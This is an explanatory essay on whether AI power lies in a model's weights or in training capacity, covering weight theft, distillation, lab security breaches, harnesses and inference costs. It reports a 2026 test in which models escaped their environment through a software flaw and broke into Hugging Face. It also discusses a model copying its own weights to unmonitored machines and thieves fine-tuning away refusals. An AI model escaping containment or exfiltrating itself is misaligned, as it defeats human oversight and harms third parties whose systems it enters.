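# Does AI power lie in a model's weights or in the capacity to train the next one?

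## What model weights are, and the two views of where AI power lies

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model. Anyone with the weights, suitable software and enough computer chips can run the model. Even the most capable systems' weights are stored in ordinary computer files, which are easy to copy. Governments and AI companies therefore worry that a rival state or a criminal group could obtain, in one step, a model that cost a fortune to develop.

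People who study AI disagree about how much such a copy would be worth. Some think it would keep its value for a long time. Others think it would soon be outdated, because the technology changes every few months, and that lasting power comes from training capacity: the chips, data, training systems, know-how and staff that produce the next model. The answer affects how much AI companies should spend on protecting their weights, how much governments should prioritize chip export controls, and how secure any country's lead in AI can be.

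### Making a frontier model

A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Today's frontier models are neural networks, which consist of simple calculating units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives by a separate weight, adds up the results and one further number (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed function to the next layer. The weights set how strongly one neuron affects another. RAND (2024), an American research organisation whose report on guarding weights did much to start the dispute, follows the common usage and counts the biases as weights too.

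A developer first chooses the network's architecture, the plan of how many layers it has and how they connect, and fills it with random weights. In pre-training, the developer then feeds the network an enormous body of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words, at about four tokens to three words). At every point in the text, the network predicts the next token. An algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next token, works out whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would have improved the prediction, and adjusts the weight in that direction. After trillions of corrections, the network can continue almost any text plausibly, which requires it to have learned a good deal about grammar, facts, programming and reasoning.

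Training a leading model takes a great deal of compute, meaning processing power and the chips and infrastructure that supply it. RAND cites an estimate of thousands of GPU-years for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. A GPU is the type of chip on which most AI runs, and a GPU-year is one such chip working for a year. The reported training cost was $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, reports that the cost of developing a leading system from scratch has reached hundreds of millions of dollars.

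A pre-trained network can continue text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, the developer trains it further on examples of good answers and, increasingly, through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, and the training process adjusts its weights to favour whatever scored well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent progress to post-training and to using more computing power when the model runs, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more data. Post-training changes the weights that pre-training produced, so the finished file holds the results of both.

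The developer then evaluates the model, testing what it can do and whether it could help someone do harm, for instance by attacking computer networks or making a biological weapon. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models could help people make biological weapons. Finally, the developer deploys the model by loading the weights onto large numbers of chips and letting customers send requests. Running a trained model in this way is called inference. It uses compute for every answer but does not change the weights.

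### A file that two people can hold at once

The size of a model's file is the number of weights multiplied by the space each one takes up. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each fill two terabytes, which fits on a single consumer hard drive. Developers of closed models seldom publish the number of weights, so outsiders have to estimate it. RAND wrote in 2024 that frontier models were reaching terabytes and would grow substantially, which it thought would help defenders because very large files are harder to move unnoticed.

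If someone copies the weights file, the owner can still run the model, sell access to it and train its successor, but no longer has exclusive use of it. Economists call such goods non-rival, meaning that one person's use does not reduce what is left for others. Chips and engineers are different. A chip that is busy with one company's training run cannot work on a competitor's, and an engineer whom a competitor hires stops working for the old employer. A country that wants a rival's chips has to buy, rent or smuggle each one.

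The contrast is not a clean one, because some parts of training capacity are also non-rival. Data sets, training code and algorithmic insights (techniques that make models better, or cheaper to train and run) can all spread without their owner losing them. RAND points out that a model's architecture is so much smaller than its weights that an engineer can carry it out in memory. An outsider who obtains these things gains part of the capacity to train models, but not the chips.

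Copying is also irreversible. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody can recall these open-weight models after release. The same is true of a copied model, meaning a closed frontier model whose weights someone other than the developer has obtained, because repairing the breach does not remove the copy.

### The two views

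RAND gives the basic argument for the first view, that AI power lies in a model's weights. Training a frontier model takes compute, data and refined algorithms, and the weights are the product of all three. Reproducing the model would require all of those inputs, but someone who copied the weights would need only the architecture, which the structure of the weights might reveal, and the compute for inference, which costs far less than training. RAND therefore calls weights the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, put the argument in stronger terms in the autumn of 2026, when he wrote to five AI companies that the theft of an advanced model's weights could erase the American lead.

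On the second view, a copy of the weights gives its holder one model while the original developer is already working on a better one. To keep up, the holder must train successors, which requires chips above all. *China's AI runs on American chips*, a late 2026 podcast episode from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that writes about careers and global risks, emphasizes this need for chips. It reports that the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, and that Chinese companies could not have stayed that close without American help. More recently, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* says that Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, has reportedly postponed releases because tighter American rules cut its access to rented chips, and that Chinese models may come to trail the frontier by nine months.

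This evidence supports the second view only indirectly, because it concerns companies that train their own models, and none of them is known to be running a copied American one. One of the figures also counts against that view. The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours, but its lead is only about half a year. Either chips matter less than the second view implies, or the Chinese developers have another source of progress.

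Chinese developers' handling of their own weights is just as hard to interpret. Most of the leading ones publish their best models for free, which would be strange if the weights were the main source of their power, and which fits the idea that power lies in the capacity to make the next model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) draws a different conclusion. In a joint report of November 2026, it describes the free release of weights as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and finds that the strategy has begun to earn money from that dependence. On that account, finished weights are a source of power even when everyone has them, but the power is that of a supplier whose customers expect the next version.

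### How the dispute arose in 2024

The concern slightly predates the argument. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", warning that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. Later that year an outsider broke into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4, and Aschenbrenner sent the memo to some members of the board. OpenAI maintains that the intruder saw only message channels open to the whole company. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters story of November 2026 that relies largely on unnamed sources, reports both events.

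RAND published an interim report on securing weights in 2023 and the final one in 2024, after interviewing 32 experts from national security agencies, the security industry and AI companies. It concentrated on weights because they bring together everything that goes into a model and are easier to protect than the alternatives. Many employees need to know a model's architecture, but few need to read the whole file of weights. RAND was mainly concerned about the future. Models might improve quickly and adequate protection would take years to build, so RAND argued that companies had to begin at once.

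In June 2024 Aschenbrenner, who had left OpenAI, published Situational Awareness, a long essay on the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant systems able to do the work of human experts. He shared RAND's alarm about security but thought the importance of protecting weights would change over time. Stealing GPT-4 "without the underlying recipe doesn't do that much for the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party), he wrote, and he thought algorithmic secrets were more urgent to protect for the time being. But he thought the theft of weights from a later system, one able to do AI research by itself, would be a disaster, because China could set thousands of copies to work on improving AI and any American lead would vanish.

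Aschenbrenner compared the theft of model weights to the Nazis obtaining an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb made at Los Alamos. The comparison assumes that what is stolen stays useful. A bomb is just as destructive five years after its theft, but the usefulness of a model depends in part on what everyone else has by then. Aschenbrenner's own judgement about GPT-4 has held up: by November 2026 OpenAI was offering GPT-6.2, and a copy of the 2023 model would be of little help in competing with it. His claim about the later system depends on its ability to do research. A model that can do research is itself part of training capacity, so whoever copied it would gain some of what the second view treats as the real source of power. Since 2024, much of the argument has been about whether and when models reach that point.

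### The record of theft

There is little public evidence of stolen weights. RAND counted one certain case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. The sources it cites indicate that these were Meta's LLaMA, which appeared online in March 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. Neither case is known to have involved a foreign government. The Reuters reporter Alper wrote in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* (around 1 October 2026) that few cases of stolen weights were known, but that there were many reports of Chinese companies extracting capabilities from American models by other means.

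The other means is distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* calls the first model the student and the second the teacher. The student acquires some of the teacher's abilities but has its own weights, not a copy of the teacher's, so distillation is not theft of weights, although political speeches often mention the two together. Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China’s Nation-State Hacking Operations* reports that Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese laboratories had sent millions of queries to its Claude model through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The House Homeland Security Committee says that much of China's apparent progress rests on such extraction, which would help explain how its developers stay close with so few chips. Several of the Chinese laboratories deny it, according to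 Tom's Hardware.

The second half of 2026 brought a run of security failures at the leading companies, and in none of them is a model known to have been lost:

| When (2026) | What happened | What the company says about weights |
|---|---|---|
| July | Three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI reached OpenAI's main store of internal code | OpenAI does not keep weights there |
| October | The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive meeting room | OpenAI has "no indications" that he took any |
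| October | Cathedral, a security start-up, entered Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems | Anthropic says Cathedral did not reach them |

NDTV, Information Age's *OpenAI worker arrested after recording device found in office* and TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reported these events. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) offers an explanation for the pattern, which is that each laboratory is in effect two companies. One builds models behind heavy protection. The other, which the intruders all entered, pays salaries and holds meetings with the same office software as any other firm.

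That is reassuring about weights but much less so about know-how. Hacktron AI saw source code. Reuters reported that Cathedral gained access to channels where Anthropic's staff discussed sensitive details of their models. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted a former Google employee for taking thousands of pages of confidential AI documents on behalf of China. In each case, the material that got out, or could have, was part of the capacity to train models.

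The statements that no weights were taken are weak evidence because they come from the companies concerned, which have customers and investors to reassure, and "no indications" is a narrower claim than a denial. A government that had copied a frontier model would also have good reason to keep quiet about it. Infosecurity Magazine cites Google research from September 2026 that found Chinese groups targeting proprietary AI research and models. The few known cases are therefore a minimum, and we can infer little from them about what a determined state could do or has done.

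### What, against whom, for how long

Much of the dispute depends on what the power can be used to do, against whom, and for how long, which the word "power" tends to leave unclear.

Only some uses of a model's weights depend on the model being ahead of its competitors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Anyone who copied the weights behind such an agent would still have that ability a year later, even if newer models had appeared. A company that copied them to sell a chatbot would lose its customers to the first competitor with a better one.

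A model's power depends as much on the opponent as on the task. An old model that finds flaws in software is dangerous to a hospital that has not updated its computers since the model came out, but much less dangerous to a government agency whose staff have already used a newer model to find and fix the same flaws.

The advantage of having a copy of a model's weights lasts longer when better models are slower to appear. It also depends on what the holder does in that time. Six months with a frontier model may be worth far more to someone who can use it to build the next one than to someone who only wants to run it.

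## What a copy of the weights contains and what it lacks

A copied model has every ability the developer trained into the original, and it is useful as soon as its holder can run it. To run it, the holder needs the architecture, suitable software and enough compute for inference. How much compute depends largely on how many people the holder wants to serve.

The holder can also change the model by fine-tuning it, which is a short additional round of training on a chosen set of examples. Fine-tuning adjusts weights that already work, so it takes far less compute than pre-training. It can make a general model better at one job, such as working with a company's own code. Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service but decide which examples to accept, while the holder of a copy can choose examples without the developer's approval.

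Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. This training changes the weights, so a copy includes the refusals. Sella Nevo, who directs the RAND centre behind the 2024 report, explains in the podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that a holder can also remove them by fine-tuning. The copy does not include the developer's other safeguards, such as filters that screen requests and staff who look for suspicious accounts, because these work only on the developer's own service. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that thieves would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that make companies careful.

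An accident in July 2026 gives some idea of what a frontier model can do with loosened safeguards. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, with lowered guardrails, in a closed environment. According to Business Standard's *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*, the models used a flaw they found in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. Someone who had copied those weights and removed the refusals would have a comparable tool without evaluators monitoring it.

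### The costs that a copy avoids

RAND describes a model's weights as the product of compute, algorithms and data, with the data rumoured to exceed ten terabytes for GPT-4. Nevo estimates that producing the weights costs at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and probably a lot more, because published training costs leave out talent and infrastructure. Someone who copies the weights avoids this entire cost. When Nevo spoke, running a model usually cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

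The two training bills he cites, for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, date from 2023. His argument is weak because it counts what the developer spent rather than what the holder of a copy saves, which is the cost of getting an equally good model some other way. That cost falls to almost nothing once somebody publishes such a model. A copy of GPT-4 would have saved its holder a great deal in 2023 but would save very little today, because anyone can download a better model for free.

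Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Nevo, asked whether the next generation of models would soon overtake a stolen one. He agreed that this mattered for competition between countries, but thought theft might still give an attacker "years of advantage relative to where they would have been otherwise". That is plausible for a state with hardly any AI industry, but much less so for China, because a copy can't take its holder past the frontier and the best Chinese models are only about half a year behind it. Nevo was more worried about misuse, since a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer has built a better one.

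The saving also applies only once, and the copy gives its holder only part of what it takes to make the next model.

### What the file leaves out

A model retains much of what was in its training text and can sometimes repeat passages of it, but nobody can recover the whole data set from the weights. RAND points out that developers often scrape their data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so a competitor can collect much of the same text. Reinforcement-learning environments, the automatically scored tasks on which the model practised during post-training, are harder to replace. A copied model has the skills it learned from these tasks, but its holder cannot train a new model on them. The copy also lacks the training code, which divides a run among thousands of chips and keeps it going when some fail.

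A copy of the weights also lacks the records of failed experiments. A finished model reflects the design choices its developer kept, so someone who has only the model cannot tell which alternatives the developer tried and dropped, and may spend months and a lot of compute repeating the same mistakes. RAND now treats this kind of knowledge as worth protecting in its own right, and in 2026 it published a separate framework for securing algorithmic insights.

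Dave Banerjee's blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?* describes a possible exception. If a company trained a model on its internal documents, or let the model keep learning while it worked inside the company, some of the company's secrets could end up in the weights. Someone with a copy could then extract those secrets by questioning the model. A commenter on the post doubted that developers train on such material. In any case, developers can control this risk, because they choose what to train on.

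### How much of the architecture the file reveals

The file stores the weights in tensors, which are blocks of numbers with fixed dimensions, and usually gives the name and size of each. An engineer can learn a lot about the model from these names and sizes. For example, one block has a row for every token, so its number of rows shows how many tokens the model uses, and a group of blocks that repeats 80 times suggests a network of 80 layers.

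The tensors do not show every calculation between them. For instance, the fixed function that each neuron applies to its total often has no weights. One contributor to the forum thread *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* suggests trying each of the standard functions and keeping the one that gives the best benchmark scores. Another thinks reconstructing the architecture could take from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many new ideas the developer put into the design. This contributor mentions Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, which took a fair amount of effort to get working properly even with a paper describing it and a faulty program to start from.

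These are rough guesses, and the highest one describes an extreme case. Nevo agrees that a holder cannot always work out the exact architecture from the weights, but considers this a small obstacle compared with producing the weights. Several people in the thread argue that anyone able to steal the weights could probably steal some of the code. Not knowing the architecture therefore seems more likely to delay a holder than to stop one.

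### Running the copy as well as its developer does

Even when its architecture is public, a model can perform badly in unfamiliar software. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a case involving vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, and Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A vLLM user tested the model's tool calls, which are structured requests for other software to do something, such as search the web. On Moonshot's own service, the model made 1,286 tool calls, all of them valid. On vLLM, only 218 succeeded out of more than 1,200 that it could have made.

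Most of the failures came from a small formatting error. vLLM left out the marker for the start of the model's reply, so the model continued the user's text. Moonshot's service also corrected the labels on earlier tool calls before passing them to the model, which vLLM did not. After repairs, about a thousand calls succeeded, but more than 300 were still invalid. Moonshot's service has another component, which vLLM lacked, that stops the model from calling tools the user has not offered. Moonshot's own account, Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, reports widespread differences between its official service and other companies' versions of its models.

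Moonshot's engineers helped to find and fix these errors, and nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic would do the same for a thief. On the other hand, the errors were ordinary software bugs. If the copied model were already on sale, the thief could buy access to the official version, give both the same questions and look for differences. With an unreleased model, there would be nothing to compare the copy against.

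### The same model in two harnesses

A harness is the software around a model that determines which tools the model can use, what it can remember and how much of its earlier work it sees at each step. ARC-AGI-3, a test made by the ARC Prize Foundation, shows how much the harness can matter. The test consists of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many levels a model completes and how many actions it needs compared with people playing for the first time.

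In September 2026 the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most advanced model, in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's reasoning between steps and condenses the conversation when it gets long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness, for about $26,000, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, for about $19,000. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter.

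The weights were the same throughout, so a thief who copied them and ran them in a basic program would have had a much weaker system, at least for these games, than a customer using OpenAI's full set of features.

The thief would soon have caught up, though. OpenAI's adapter relies on features that the company documents for any developer, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained both methods in July. The thief could save the model's reasoning, feed it back at the next step and ask the model to summarise old material. Anyone who runs the weights sees everything the model generates, so the thief would have an advantage over ARC Prize, which cannot read the reasoning that OpenAI's service preserves. OpenAI also says that it trains its models to work with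 retained reasoning, so the weights already contain part of what makes the method effective.

Outsiders have since built harnesses that work better than some of the developers' own. In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model write its theory of each game as a computer program. Their harness checks the program against everything that has happened so far, uses it to search for a plan, and stops the plan as soon as a prediction fails. NVIDIA used a harness with a long-term memory and a supervisor that redirects the model when it gets stuck.

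| Model | Score in a simpler harness | Score in a fuller harness | Source of the fuller harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize, with OpenAI's features |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% (Anthropic's coding tool) | 99.2% | Zeng and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 30% | 100% | NVIDIA |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Astra's scores come from games that ARC Prize does not publish, whereas the fuller harnesses in the other rows ran on 25 public games that the harness makers could study in advance. NVIDIA warns that its own comparison was not controlled. But the table shows that people with no access to a developer's private software can get very high scores out of its models. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar result for Opus 5 with an open-source harness.

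Better weights still make a large difference when the harness stays the same. Astra scored 62.7%, while the best previous result was the 30.2% that ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported in July.

Harnesses also matter outside games, and people keep improving them after a model is finished. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) gives the example of GPT-4, which solved 2.7% of the real software problems in SWE-bench Lite with an early harness and 28.3% with a later one, without any retraining. A copied model can therefore become more useful over the years, but people with newer models can use better harnesses too, so the holder will not necessarily catch up.

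### Who would want a copy

In a post he describes as hastily written, Banerjee lists several possible motives for stealing a frontier model's weights, though some of the entries are reasons why a theft might disappoint the thief.

One of these is about selling access. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights, claims that a competitor could serve a stolen model at "negligible marginal cost" and wipe out the original provider's advantage. Banerjee thinks a thief would earn little, because large providers can serve each customer more cheaply and a state such as Russia has too few chips to match OpenAI's prices. If the stolen model were unreleased and better than anything on sale, the developer could release it and undercut the thief, perhaps after a bureaucratic delay. Chinese companies would also struggle to find enough chips. The head of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, told investors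 that he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*. He was talking about training, but a company that short of chips has few to spare for serving customers.

Banerjee's argument is convincing for worldwide sales. It is weaker for a company that already has chips and customers in a country where the American developer does not sell, because the company would not have to compete on price with the original there. Such a company would still risk exposure because, as Banerjee notes, a developer can train a model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase and then try the phrase on any service it suspects.

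A thief could instead sell the file itself to another government, perhaps for $100 million or more. Banerjee doubts it would be worth that much if free open-weight models were only a couple of months behind. The gap looks closer to half a year, which would make the file more valuable than he assumes. But each buyer could also copy and resell it, so the price would probably fall quickly after the first sale.

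Activists might publish stolen weights because they believe AI models should be free to all. Banerjee considers this very unlikely because he expects such groups to lack the skill and a state that did it to face diplomatic consequences. The 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA shows that weights can end up on the internet, though Meta guarded that model far less closely than companies guard frontier models today.

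Banerjee also raises the possibility that the thief is the model itself. A model with goals its makers did not intend might copy its own weights to computers where nobody was monitoring it. The July accident showed that models can break out of a test environment and into another company's systems. OpenAI said the models were looking for information to help them with the evaluation, so the accident is evidence of the ability but not of the motive. Like a human thief, an escaped model would need chips and working software.

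Misuse is a much stronger motive, because it requires little beyond the weights. Banerjee mentions mass surveillance, bioterrorism and weapons development. A security service or weapons programme doesn't need to attract customers or compete on price, and a private copy would let it work without the developer seeing its questions.

A thief might also want early access to a model that its developer has not released. Banerjee thinks this would be valuable if the model could speed up the thief's own AI research, but is unsure that it would be worth much otherwise. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model in July, and Anthropic at first limited the release of its Mythos model. Anyone can rent most of the abilities of a model that is already on sale, so a stolen copy mainly adds privacy and freedom from restrictions. Stealing the weights may be the only way for an outsider to use an unreleased model,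 but that advantage lasts only until the developer releases it or a better one.

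## The chips needed to run a copied model

Two people with the same weights have equally capable models, but they may get very different amounts of work out of them, because the person with more chips can set the model to work on more tasks at once. Each task or user occupies one running copy of the model. All the running copies on a group of chips share one set of weights, and a rough formula gives their number:

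running copies = chips × output per chip ÷ output each running copy needs

The holder of a copied model decides how many chips to run it on, but the model affects how much work those chips can do. A larger model produces fewer tokens per second on each chip, and a model that reasons at length needs more tokens to finish each task.

### One model on two fleets

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has published most of the figures needed for a worked example. Its *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) covers Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion weights. Developers of closed models do not publish comparable details. Epoch guesses that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, is significantly larger than Kimi, so fewer instances of a copied frontier model would probably run than in the example below.

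Epoch calculated the theoretical performance of Nvidia's GB200 chips, then corrected it against 111 real tests. It estimates that a rack of 72 chips produces about 400,000 output tokens per second when each request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. It assumes that 35 tokens per second is the slowest speed users find acceptable. Dividing 400,000 by 35 gives about 11,400 running copies per rack, or nearly 160 per chip.

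Longer requests reduce the number sharply, because the model has to take all the earlier text into account. Coding agents typically send about 25,000 tokens at a time, and some send far more. The table's per-rack figures are Epoch's totals for all GB200 and newer GB300 racks Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, divided by the number of racks.

The smaller fleet has 16,000 chips, the number of Huawei chips the head of DeepSeek said he could get. The table generously counts them as equal to Nvidia's. The larger fleet is Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) lists it as the largest known, with the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. The H100 is an older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power. A GB200 can do about 2.5 times as many operations per second, so Colossus 2 equals about 600,000 GB200s.

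| Length of each request | Running copies per rack | On 16,000 chips | On 600,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 12,000 | 2.6 million | 99 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 3,600 | 790,000 | 30 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 300 | 66,000 | 2.5 million |

The owner of the larger fleet can run about 37 times as many copies of the same model. Running more copies at a slower speed on the smaller fleet would not close the gap, because its total output would stay the same.

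The table overstates what either owner would achieve in practice because it assumes that every chip runs the model at full capacity all day. However, it underestimates how much agent work the chips could handle because it treats each request as new text. Agents mostly reread their own earlier work, which the chips can keep in memory and reuse with much less computation. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that more than 85% of the tokens agents used on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, came from stored text.

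Small operators also tend to use their chips less efficiently. The chips have to read the weights from memory to produce each new token, and one reading can serve hundreds of users at once. For Kimi, each reading is about 500 gigabytes, even with the weights compressed to half a byte each. In Epoch AI's uncorrected calculation for short requests, a rack reaches its maximum output at about 870 simultaneous users. With 100 users, it would produce about a sixth as much. This is one reason, as Banerjee argued, a large provider could undercut a thief who sold access to a stolen model.

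The choice of model matters as much as the chips. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, used the same method to estimate how many agents could run on the chips that manufacturers can build through 2027. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives their range for frontier models as 33 to 171 million. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient open-weight model, the number is about 1.9 billion. Someone short of chips might therefore get more work out of a free, efficient model than out of a stolen frontier model, if the free one is good enough for the job.

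### Toby Ord's argument

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2025), argues that weights could become less worth stealing if most future progress comes from using more inference on each task, because a copied model would then take more compute to run. Ord was responding to reports that pre-training models much larger than GPT-4 brought only modest gains. Meanwhile, OpenAI had released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, which did better on hard mathematics problems the more compute it used on each one.

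When a developer improves a model through more pre-training, it pays for the training once, and anyone who copies the weights gets the improvement for free. If the improvement comes from longer reasoning, whoever runs the model has to pay for the extra computation on every task.

Ord imagines that pre-training stays at roughly GPT-4's level while the inference spent on each task grows 100-fold. A thief would then save only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which was falling about fourfold a year as algorithms improved and chips became cheaper. The thief would still have to pay for 100 times as much inference. Ord argues that running the model on anything like the scale of today's leading services would cost much more than the training the thief had avoided.

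The number of running copies would fall by the same factor. In the example above, the smaller fleet could work on about 660 tasks with long requests at once instead of 66,000, and Colossus 2 on 25,000 instead of 2.5 million. The ratio would stay the same, but the smaller fleet would no longer be much use for work that needs many copies.

Ord offers a rule of thumb for comparing the two kinds of progress, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

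effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

A 100-fold increase in inference is two orders of magnitude. Multiplying by 0.7 gives 1.4, and 10 to the power of 1.4 is about 25, so the model should perform about as well as one with 25 times more pre-training compute and ordinary inference. Ord bases this rough rule on research suggesting that ten times more inference is often worth between half an order of magnitude and a whole one, so a 100-fold increase could be equivalent to anything from 10 to 100 times more pre-training.

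He also warns that many methods of using extra inference reach a plateau, beyond which more compute does not help. Someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual compute might waste most of it. Raising the plateau takes a lot of research, although developers were making rapid progress when Ord wrote. OpenAI had shown that its o3 model could use 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model. A thief would be limited by the copied model's plateau unless a better harness or further training raised it.

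The plateaus also reveal a weakness in the argument. Models learn to make good use of long reasoning through reinforcement learning. A thief who copied o3 would get much more than a GPT-4-level model, because the copy would include the trained ability to turn extra compute into better answers. Ord sets this aside by assuming that such training takes little compute compared with inference, but a thief who lacked the skills to do the training would find the ability more valuable than the chips needed to produce it.

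### What has happened to the cost of inference

Ord's assumption that training compute would level off has not held. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020. That average could hide a recent slowdown, but frontier models in 2026 still take far more compute to train than GPT-4 did, and someone who stole their weights would not have to pay for that training.

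He was right that inference would become much more expensive at the frontier. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected current and past prices for running models on standard tests. They found that the price of running frontier models was rising 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer.

Developers' spending also supports Ord's point about scale. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, including research and training, in the third quarter of 2026. If inference took 44% of that, Epoch's estimate of OpenAI's share in 2025, Anthropic spent more than $4 billion running models in those three months. For a thief who wanted to serve as many customers, the hundreds of millions saved on training would be a small part of the total cost.

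Gundlach and colleagues also found an opposite trend, in which the price of reaching any fixed level of performance had been falling by five to ten times a year. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to a later essay by Ord, uses this kind of fall to argue that high inference costs are temporary. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Even with GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost had fallen to about a third in eight months.

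If costs fell tenfold a year, a task that cost $50,000 at first would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises a more recent Epoch estimate that costs have fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. Epoch is cautious about such figures because they rely on benchmarks, and small models distilled from larger ones do unusually well on benchmarks but tend to be less reliable elsewhere.

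A thief would benefit from only part of this fall. Much of it comes from new models that are smaller or reason more concisely, and these do not make a stolen model cheaper to run. The thief would gain from better software for running models and from cheaper chips. Epoch AI finds that chips' performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year. One software technique, in which a small model drafts several tokens ahead for the large one to check, raises total output by 1.6 to 2 times. These gains are small next to a tenfold annual fall. Unless the thief had enough compute and skill to distil the stolen model into a smaller one, newer models would soon give the same answers for much less money.

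Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, has raised a more basic objection to the idea that progress comes from spending more on inference. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, it points out that models use more compute partly because people give them larger tasks. A model that uses ten times as much compute on a job that would take a person ten times as long still uses the same amount per hour of human work. Another Redwood Research post looks at the longest software tasks that frontier models complete half the time, as measured by the research organisation METR. The models do these tasks for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that percentage has not risen as the tasks have grown longer.

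This weakens Ord's case considerably. If his 100-fold increase went toward better answers to the same questions, a thief's chips would complete a hundredth as many tasks. If it went toward tasks 100 times as long, the thief would get about as much work from each chip as before. The evidence from METR's tasks fits the second possibility better, at least for software. The thief's total output would still depend on the number of chips, but an increase in compute per task would not by itself make the stolen weights less valuable.

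### When a few copies are enough

The shortage of chips matters most for uses that need many running copies. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated in October 2025 that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day, or 220 million a second. The smaller fleet of 16,000 good chips, running a model like Kimi nonstop on short requests, could produce at most about 93 million a second. That would not have been enough to serve OpenAI's customers a year ago.

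Finding a flaw in one piece of software, or solving one technical problem in a weapons programme, takes far less computing power. A single rack could run about 300 copies on long requests. If each task needed 100 times the usual inference, the rack could still work on three at a time. A thief with a few such tasks might accept an enormous cost for each, and would have little reason to care about the cost of serving millions of people.

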